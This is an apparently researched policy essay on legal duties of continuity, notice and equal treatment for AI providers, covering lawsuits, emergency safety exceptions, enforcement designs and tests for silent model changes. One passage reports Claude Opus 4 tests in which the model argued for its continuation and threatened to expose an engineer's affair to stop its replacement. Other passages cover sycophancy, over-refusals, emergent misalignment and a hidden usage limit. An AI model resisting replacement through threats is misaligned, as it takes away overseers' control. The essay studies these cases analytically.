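In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought Raine's case and about a dozen others together in one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs,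 filed three more suits in October and expects those suits to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded promises of safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase use and build dependency. Florida had filed a similar case in June.

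The allegations in these cases are unproven, and it will often be hard to separate ChatGPT's influence from everything else in a person's life. Other suits concern medical advice. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a family's claim that ChatGPT helped a woman reduce her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. In a case about an accidental overdose, the family's side wants OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until testing shows it is safe, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

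That demand conflicts with a duty of continuity. Many of the people who protested against GPT-4o's removal wanted to keep its warmth, which the Raine family's lawyers describe as part of the defect. If OpenAI had owed a strict duty to keep GPT-4o running, it could have faced claims both for withdrawing it and for leaving it in place. A continuity statute should therefore explicitly allow a provider to withdraw a model that it reasonably believes is causing serious harm.

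#### How attachment delays a withdrawal

Users can delay a model's withdrawal even without a legal right to the model. In August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of withdrawing it because people who loved it complained. VentureBeat describes a loop in which the model pleased people, they used it more, and they became more willing to campaign for it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and treated the campaign as evidence of the problem.

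Roon's argument goes too far if it implies that customer loyalty always signals a dangerous product. OpenAI found that some of the users who wanted GPT-4o back needed more time to move creative work to another model. But people who depend on a sycophantic model are poor judges of whether it is good for them, so a strong protest is not much evidence that a model is either safe or dangerous.

Commercial pressure pushes the same way. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company in that position might welcome a continuity duty as a reason to leave a popular but harmful model unchanged.

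### Attackers, side effects and tests of replacement

Advance notice of a fix can help attackers. Suppose a provider announces that in fifteen days it will block a method of getting cyberattack instructions from its model. Anyone who knows the method will hurry to use it, and others will start looking for it. For the same reason, software companies usually release a fix before they publish details of the flaw.

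Attackers could also compare the old version of a model with the new one to work out what flaw was fixed, as they often do with software patches. If the old version is still available, they could then exploit the flaw there. A provider that keeps old snapshots running should therefore be able to put a new classifier in front of all of them at once, without notice.

The argument for secrecy doesn't apply to every safety fix. GPT-4o flattered users in April 2025 without any special prompting, so OpenAI wouldn't have helped attackers by announcing the fix in advance. Secrecy is justified if, and only as long as, publicity would make misuse easier.

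#### Repairs with side effects

Retraining can also introduce new faults. With the April update, OpenAI set out to respond better to user feedback and produced a sycophantic model. Betley and colleagues found an even less expected effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original almost never did.

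Making a model more cautious often makes it refuse harmless requests too. In January 2026 OpenAI said it was working to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and responses that users found overly cautious or preachy. The company didn't say how common these were or which training had caused them, so the statement is weak evidence about any particular update. The false positives from Claude Fable 5's classifiers are better documented, but they came from filters, not retraining.

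Excess refusals also harm people, though the harm is harder to see. A nurse who can't get an answer about a dangerous dose may make a worse decision. A test of a safety update should therefore measure refusals of legitimate requests as well as the behaviour the provider wanted to reduce. Otherwise, a provider could pass the test by making its model refuse almost everything.

#### How Claude models responded to replacement

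Models have also behaved badly in some tests when they learned they were about to be replaced. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in fictional scenarios, argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline, and more so if the replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. In one scenario, described in the model's system card, Claude learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement.

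Anthropic is trying to train models to respond better to such situations. It has promised to preserve the weights of released models, partly to make retirement less concerning to them. It also interviews models before they retire and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them. In the pilot of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who valued particular models.

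The tests could support either side of the argument about continuity. A longer notice period gives a model working as an agent more time to come across news of its replacement. But if preserving old models makes this behaviour less likely, some form of continuity could improve safety. The scenarios were artificial and designed to leave the model few choices, so they do not show that a real retirement would go wrong. The tests are a reason to limit what a model can do while its provider is replacing it, but a fairly weak reason to change how much notice users get.

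### Safety exceptions in other rules

OpenAI promises six months' notice for API models, but when "safety or compliance concerns" shorten that period, it promises only as much warning as reasonably possible. This is flexible enough for a real emergency, but the policy doesn't define a safety concern, require OpenAI to explain one, or give customers a way to challenge it. "Compliance" is even broader and could cover anything from a court order to a change in the company's own reading of a law.

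Gas and electricity companies have a narrower exception. State rules commonly let them cut off a hazardous connection without advance notice. A technician who finds gas leaking from a boiler can shut the valve immediately, and the company must restore service once the leak is fixed. The exception is hard to abuse because another technician can check for gas. An AI provider's claim that a model is harming people is much harder to verify.

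California's wildfire rules are a closer comparison because they let electricity companies cut power to whole districts based on a prediction that strong winds might cause a line to start a fire. The companies are expected to warn customers where possible and must report to the state commission within ten business days of the shutoff. The commission can decide afterwards that a company acted badly, as it did when it penalised the utility PG&E $106 million over shutoffs in autumn 2019, partly for failing to notify about 50,000 customers. Bill credits PG&E had already given covered most of the sum.

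#### Pre-approved change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses another method for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can describe future changes when it first applies to sell a device, and the FDA reviews the description together with the application. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that this predetermined change control plan has three parts:

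1. The manufacturer lists each change it expects to make and the performance it expects afterwards.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and release the change, including the criteria the new version must meet.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes these plans as a way to let manufacturers keep improving a device without a new submission for every modification. A manufacturer can make a later change without another submission if the change is in the plan, follows the agreed methods and meets the criteria. If the change is outside the plan or fails a test, the manufacturer must check whether it needs a new submission, and it usually will. Plans are optional, and the FDA must generally review changes to the plan itself.

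A similar plan for an AI assistant could cover recurring repairs. The provider might commit in advance that an update to reduce sycophancy must cut it by at least half on an agreed test, while raising refusals by no more than one percentage point and negative flips by no more than two. An update that met those conditions could be released immediately. The third part of the plan would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because each of its changes looked good alone but they caused trouble in combination.

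But a plan can't cover a fault that nobody has foreseen. In early 2025, OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before deployment, so a plan it wrote then would probably have left sycophancy out. Approved plans are best for routine repairs, and a provider would still need an exception for unforeseen faults.

General-purpose models are also hard to regulate under the FDA's current system. In August, FDA (2026) asked for advice on regulating devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency thinks such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for its usual testing to be practical. The agency suggests evaluating them partly like clinicians, with set tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It would evaluate the device as deployed, because the foundation model alone does not determine what patients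 and doctors receive.

According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. If a medical regulator adopts that approach for some devices, it would be odd to require stricter advance approval for every update to a general assistant. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the FDA is only asking questions and has not issued even draft guidance in this document.

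One of those questions concerns master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that a device maker can rely on without seeing it. Eglovitch mentions that device makers know little about the models they build on, and master files could help with that. If a hospital tool runs on an alias and the provider retrains the model behind it, the tool may no longer match what the FDA approved. Device makers therefore have a stronger claim than most customers to a fixed snapshot and early notice, even for changes that make the model safer on average.

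### An emergency exception for AI assistants

California's shutoff rules suggest a workable order of events, in which the company acts first, explains soon afterwards and faces a review later. An exception for AI could work like this:

1. **Immediately:** the provider may change or withdraw any part of the service if it has evidence that the current version is causing serious harm or is about to. It must record that evidence before it acts. It may always return to a recent version unless it knows that version to be more dangerous.
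2. **Within a day:** it tells affected users what has changed in general terms, and which alternatives remain. API customers get the same information in a form their software can read.
3. **Within fifteen days:** it publishes test results for both versions, including refusals and negative flips. It can keep the details of an attack out of the public report but must give them to the reviewer.
4. **Within sixty days:** an independent reviewer decides whether the evidence justified acting without notice, and whether a narrower change would have worked.

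The change would be provisional until the review. If the reviewer found there had been no emergency, the provider would have to offer the old version again and follow the ordinary notice or retirement process.

The exception would have added little work for OpenAI in April 2025. The company could still have changed the prompt on Sunday night and begun the rollback on Monday. It would have had to publish its first explanation about a day earlier and add figures to its 2 May account, which describes the tests but gives no results. Reviewers could then have asked why the restored version was acceptable when Altman had also called it too sycophantic, and OpenAI might then have made the next repair before August.

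Snapshots need more care because business software depends on them. The provider should first try to protect a faulty snapshot with a classifier, which may leave most uses intact. If it has to withdraw the snapshot, it should give each customer either an error or a substitute model, whichever they chose in advance.

The disclosure requirement could give plaintiffs evidence against AI companies. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in a strict product-liability case. A company that tells the public it changed its model for safety reasons may therefore be helping plaintiffs who sue it there. The court reasoned that a large manufacturer was unlikely to leave a defect in place just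 to avoid creating evidence, and that may be true of OpenAI too. But company lawyers could still insist on vaguer notices. A statute could bar plaintiffs from using the emergency notice itself to prove a defect, while still letting them obtain the underlying test results.

### Commercial changes presented as safety fixes

An exception that removes fifteen days' notice is worth money, so some providers would stretch it. Almost any update has some safety benefit, and a cheaper model may well be a safer one. The exception should therefore depend on how serious and how immediate the harm is, since the word "safety" by itself excludes very little. Applied to changes that companies have really made, it would give these results:

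| Change | Would the exception apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | The model was encouraging harmful behaviour, and users lost a version that was only days old |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | No | Anthropic wanted to make the product faster |
| Hidden limit on frontier AI development in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No | Anthropic didn't tell users, and the danger was neither immediate nor certain |
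| GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Probably not | OpenAI cited low use and better successors, and had offered the model for six months since restoring it |

GPT-4o's removal is the hardest of these cases. By February 2026, OpenAI had several reasons to regard the model as unsafe, including the lawsuits and the comparisons with GPT-5. It could have cited these, but a reviewer would have asked why the danger had become urgent that month. New evidence, such as a sudden rise in harmful conversations, would have been a good answer. Without it, the ordinary transition period should have applied, with stronger safeguards on the model until that period ended.

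Loosening a safeguard should never qualify. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. A company could sincerely describe such a change as good for users' wellbeing, but delaying it by two weeks would endanger no one and would give outsiders time to test the claim.

A reviewer can judge a company's motives only indirectly, by checking its records. A provider that acted for safety should be able to produce complaints, test results or incident reports from before the change. It should have applied the same restriction to its affiliates and, unless it can explain the difference, to its own staff. The harmful behaviour should also have become rarer after the change. If a "safety" update left the behaviour unchanged but halved the computation used for each answer, the reviewer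 would have good reason to suspect another motive.

Penalties have to make false claims unprofitable. Suppose a mislabelled change saves a provider $10 million before the review, and the reviewer detects half of such cases. The provider must then lose more than $20 million when it is caught, or mislabelling will still be profitable on average. But a provider that feared such a penalty for an honest mistake might hesitate to fix a dangerous model. The penalty should therefore apply only if the provider had no real evidence or knew that its stated reason was false.

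Refunds can remove much of the temptation without anyone having to prove intent. If an emergency change moves customers to a cheaper model, they should pay that model's price from the first day. If the provider withdraws a model that subscribers paid extra to use, it should refund the extra charge for the rest of the billing period. A provider with a real emergency would lose little, since its main concern would be to stop the harm.

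## Who would enforce the duties, and what could be used instead

An emergency exception needs a reviewer, and the other duties need someone to enforce them too. Lawmakers could choose among four designs:

| Design | Who acts | Typical time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance filing and approval | The provider files, and a regulator may object | 7 to 31 days for most telephone filings | It delays harmless changes |
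| General rule enforced by complaints | An injured customer complains | Months or years | The customer may be out of business before the ruling |
| Licence conditions | A regulator decides who may operate | About four months for a complete US bank application | The main penalty, closure, also hurts users |
| Mandatory contract terms | A legislature writes the terms, and customers enforce them | Immediate effect, but months or years to win a claim | Few people sue over $20 |

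### How each design works

Advance filing works better for rare, large decisions, such as retiring a popular model, than for daily changes. It can also hurt customers. In *AT&T v. Central Office Telephone* (1998), a reseller of AT&T's services alleged that AT&T had promised it faster service and better billing than the published tariff provided. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the tariff overrode any private promise. An AI statute should therefore treat filed terms as a minimum, so that a customer such as a hospital can still enforce a better contract.

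A complaint system leaves harmless changes alone, but it is slow. The FCC took nine months to rule on Comcast's interference with BitTorrent, while Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice. Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed neutrality rule would probably depend on complaints, so it would need a way to restore access while a case is pending.

Licensing gives the regulator power over a company before anything goes wrong. But if the only serious penalty is closure, officials may hesitate to impose it, and millions of people could lose their assistant if the company is closed. Licensing also gives officials a way to punish a company for an unrelated dispute, a real risk given the Department of Defense's treatment of Anthropic. Smaller penalties and quick court review would reduce both problems.

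A law could require every subscription contract to include a notice period, a right to export data and refunds, without creating a new agency. Business customers could enforce these terms fairly well, but consumers usually have too little at stake to sue. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, and the Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a clause that barred customers from suing as a group. The US law on electronic payments partly solves the problem of small stakes by entitling an individual who wins to between $100 and $1,000 in addition to any actual loss. An AI statute could do the same and ban clauses that rule out group claims.

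### Where the current proposals fit

Sitaraman offers a set of regulatory tools rather than a bill. He asks which layers of the AI supply chain need regulation and which tools suit each, and he counts continuity of service among the historic goals of utility law. Narechania and Sitaraman list the main tools as structural separation (stopping one company from owning businesses at different layers), nondiscrimination, open access, price regulation and interoperability. Price regulation would require companies to file prices in advance, while enforcement of nondiscrimination could rely on complaints.

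Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a licensing scheme, released as a framework on 1 October 2026. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). She took continuous supervision and structural separation from bank charters, and testing before release from the rules on nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. The government would shut down companies that don't comply. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that unions and the public interest would get seats on company boards.

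The charter that Jayapal proposes in her op-ed *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) is mainly meant to prevent harm. She wants to ban models that could escape human control and chatbots that make children emotionally dependent. She does not propose that companies serve all comers or give notice before they change a model. The charter could include these duties as conditions, but its central penalty is to close companies that break the rules, which conflicts with continuity because their users would have to find another service.

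Separation could interrupt service too. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that Jayapal said, when asked on 1 December, that Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud or its AI systems. Customers who use both would need the buyer to honour their contracts during the transition.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without a new statute by treating secret changes to a model as unfair or deceptive. But Congress added extra steps to rulemaking on unfair or deceptive practices in 1975, and the legal scholar Jeffrey Lubbers found that such rules took about five and a half years on average. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out one of these rules, on cancelling subscriptions, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. Srinivasan's plan for assistant neutrality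 relies on the FTC's separate power over unfair methods of competition, but a federal court in Texas held in 2024 that the agency can't make substantive rules under that power.

The FTC can also sue one company at a time. In 2014 it accused AT&T of advertising unlimited data while slowing heavy users' connections, and AT&T paid $60 million to settle in 2019. Before settling, AT&T argued that it was exempt from the FTC's authority because it was a common carrier, but an appeals court held that the exemption covers only common-carrier services. A statute that made AI assistants common carriers under the Communications Act could therefore unintentionally weaken the FTC's power over them, unless Congress expressly preserved it.

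### The order to reopen WhatsApp

EU competition law also works case by case, but the European Commission can order a company to restore access before it finishes investigating. It did this for AI assistants in June 2026.

Meta owns WhatsApp and has its own assistant, Meta AI. Meta used to let assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity reach WhatsApp's users through the same API that other businesses use. In October 2025 it announced a ban on rival general-purpose assistants, and the ban took effect on 15 January 2026. In March it let them back in for a fee. Ribera said that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

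On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that such an order requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, or up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

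The Commission has since published the full decision, which rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that paid access was good enough, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta said it would appeal. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta called the order regulatory overreach that lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, written after the five days had passed, found no public confirmation that Meta had complied.

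Meta has a point about OpenAI, which can afford to pay. But the Commission would have needed much longer to calculate a fair fee, and it could write its order easily by taking the details from Meta's old terms. The fee also shows why an access duty needs some rule about price. Without one, a provider could comply while charging more than anyone can pay.

This was fast for competition law, but rivals still went almost five months without access on the old terms. The remedy is also uncertain. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019, and Steptoe notes that when the Commission imposed them on the data company IMS Health in 2001, a court suspended them within months.

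The order protects companies that already had access better than newcomers. Steptoe explains that a dominant company that refuses access for the first time generally breaks EU law only if competitors can't do without that access, and that the threshold is lower when it withdraws access it has already granted. The lower threshold would have helped Windsurf, but it could also discourage companies from opening their systems at all. A harder problem for Windsurf is that Anthropic would have to be dominant. The Commission generally considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share, which is roughly Menlo's estimate of Anthropic's share of API spending.

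### How a breach would come to light

Customers notice some breaches themselves, such as the removal of a model or the closure of their account. A regulator can easily find price discrimination if providers report their contracts to it. Silent changes to a model are harder to detect, because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

A tester can look for a change by putting the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin worked out such a method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their test gives each pair of answers a similarity score, *k*, and combines the averages:

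MMD² = average *k*(reference, reference) + average *k*(API, API) − 2 × average *k*(reference, API)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the API's answers resemble the reference answers about as much as the reference answers resemble one another, and the result is close to zero. If the result is larger than chance would normally produce, the tester concludes that the models differ.

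With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing or fine-tuning the weights, so it missed a typical change a little under a quarter of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of the 11. A host can compress a model to save memory without making it noticeably worse, so the result doesn't show that all 11 were cheating customers.

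*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a test that costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. The test requests a single token and records the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it works only if the API returns those probabilities, and many providers withhold them.

A regulator that tested often would also need a stricter threshold. Daily tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year for each model. A rate of 0.1% would cut that to about one every three years, but each test would need more answers to remain as sensitive.

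Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. Customers can save answers on the day a snapshot is released and compare later answers with them. This can reveal a change, but not whether the product sold on the first day was what the provider advertised. A regulator could require the provider to keep a sealed copy of each snapshot, with its original settings, for testers to query.

#### Selective throttling

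These methods work best when a change affects every request. Cai and colleagues showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that random substitution of another model for some requests is hard to detect with tests based only on text. A tester needs about 400 attempts to notice sabotage that affects every request and lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%. If the same sabotage affects a random 1% of requests, the overall rate falls only to 59.9%, so the tester needs nearly 4 million attempts.

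Claude Fable 5's hidden limit was even narrower, affecting 0.03% of traffic. A test of 250 ordinary prompts would have had about a 93% chance of including no affected requests.

A tester who suspects a limit on a particular subject can do much better by using matched pairs, such as the same programming task described once as frontier AI research and once as weather forecasting. If the limit exists, most of the requests described as AI research would trigger it, so a few hundred pairs might be enough to detect it. This wouldn't help detect a limit on a subject that nobody thought to check, or one applied only to selected accounts.

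A provider could also treat testers better than customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI regulator should likewise test through ordinary accounts, using real customers' prompts with their permission. It would also need access to the provider's routing records and code, and employees who report hidden limits would need legal protection. An employee is probably more likely than a statistical test to expose selective throttling.

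### Capture, small companies and innovation

#### Capture by established companies

Regulators have sometimes protected the companies they were supposed to control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run a scheduled US airline, received 79 applications from would-be entrants between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Trucking companies could object when a competitor applied for a permit. After Congress relaxed those rules in 1980, the number of trucking companies roughly doubled within ten years.

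Both examples involve permission to enter a market. They are strong evidence against a charter, especially if existing companies may object to new applicants, but much weaker evidence against requiring a provider to treat customers alike. OpenAI couldn't use a notice rule to keep a start-up out, though it could lobby for a rule so complicated that only a large company could follow it. Sitaraman answers the broader objection by pointing out that utility law can help businesses that buy a service as well as consumers, so a benefit to business does not by itself prove capture.

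#### The cost of compliance

Fixed costs burden small companies most. If the duties cost every provider $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 25% for one with $20 million.

Experience with the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, suggests that the danger is real. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have been worth little or relied on data that users would rather have kept private, but a fall in entry of that size is hard to dismiss.

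The evidence from banking is more mixed. More than 100 new banks a year opened in the US between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened in total from 2009 to 2013. Adams and Gramlich estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without new regulation, mostly because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable.

A size threshold is the best reply. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets several tests, including having at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. An AI statute could apply the full duties only to companies of that size. Smaller ones would only have to keep a public log of changes and let users export their data, both of which cost little. Jayapal's framework, as she announced it, requires a charter from every AI company, so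 it would benefit most from a threshold.

A threshold gives a company just below it a reason to stop growing or to divide its business between subsidiaries. Counting related companies together and phasing in the duties over two years would reduce these incentives. A provider too small to be covered can also be the only suitable supplier for a hospital, which would then have to protect itself by contract.

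#### Slower innovation

The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that regulatory delays to voicemail and mobile phones had cost American consumers billions of dollars a year. People rarely notice this kind of loss because they don't miss a service they have never had. The risk of such losses is a strong argument against requiring advance approval of every new AI model.

This objection is weaker against the other designs, which let a provider release a model first and answer complaints later. Regulation can also help the companies that build on a network, as *Carterfone* did for makers of telephone equipment. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI can be regulated despite its rapid change, because the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even while the models improve. That seems right for rules on access and price, but a rule that named a technical method, such as a particular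 classifier, could be out of date within months.

### What could replace the duties

Other measures could give users some of the same protection with less supervision:

| Substitute | Who acts, and how fast | Duty it could replace | What it could not replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable chats and memory | The user, within hours if the tools work | A small part of continuity | The old model's behaviour, or equal treatment |
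| Routing among several providers | The business customer, within seconds after careful preparation | Most protection against outages, and some against refusal | Equal access to one particular model |
| Open-weight models | The customer or a hosting company, as soon as the model is installed | Notice and continuity for that version | Access to the best closed models |
| A publicly owned model | A government, over several years | A basic duty to serve | Fair treatment by private providers |

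#### Portability

Portability has worked well for telephone numbers. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T and MCI cut their margins on toll-free services when business customers could keep their numbers after switching. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can already download their conversations. The GDPR also entitles Europeans to a copy of the data they provided, normally within a month, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about them. An assistant's memory may contain many such inferences, so a portability rule for AI should cover all of it and require a format other assistants can read.

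Even perfect portability would move only the records, so a new model given years of conversations with an AI companion could still sound different from it. Portability also wouldn't help a coding company that pays more than its competitor for the same API.

#### Routing among several providers

A business can connect its product to several providers and switch when one fails. If two providers were each down for 44 hours a year, as Anthropic's uptime target allows, and failed independently, both would be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. But failures aren't fully independent, because providers may share a cloud platform, and customers who leave one failed service can overload another. If a tenth of each provider's downtime overlapped with the other's, the business would have no service for more than four hours a year.

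The business must also test its prompts on both models and repeat the tests whenever either one changes. Windsurf could offer Gemini when it lost direct access to Claude, but its users kept asking for Claude. Routing therefore reduces the need for an uptime duty more than the need for a nondiscrimination duty. The routing service is also another company that can substitute models, so it should tell customers which model gave each answer.

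#### Open-weight models

Open weights give the most complete protection against unannounced changes, because a company that runs its own copy decides when to update it. But running one copy of a model that needs 16 chips could cost about $420,000 a year. Smaller customers would have to rent access from a hosting company, and the 11 altered Llama services show that a host can change a model too. Testers can at least compare the host's answers with those from the published weights, which they can't do for Claude or ChatGPT.

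This protection covers only models that developers have already released. A company may keep its next model closed, and customers who need the strongest model will still depend on its provider.

#### A publicly owned model

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments and identifies four ways they fund AI: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. These offer different protection, because a government that pays a private company to run its model still depends on that company, while one that owns the model and the computers can guarantee service directly. Public researchers in Switzerland released an open model, Apertus, in 2025, though it was well behind the frontier. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator suggests that after a crash in AI investment, Congress could turn stranded data centres into a public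 cloud, which would make a public model cheaper to run.

In the United States, public ownership would bring constitutional duties that private AI companies don't have. The government could not refuse people an account because of their political views, and it might owe them notice and a hearing before it cut them off, as the city-owned utility in *Memphis Light* owed its customers. But it would have more freedom over what its own model said, and the 2025 order on "ideological neutrality" suggests that a president would want to use that freedom. Users would also need a private alternative in case the service shut down because Congress failed to pass a budget.
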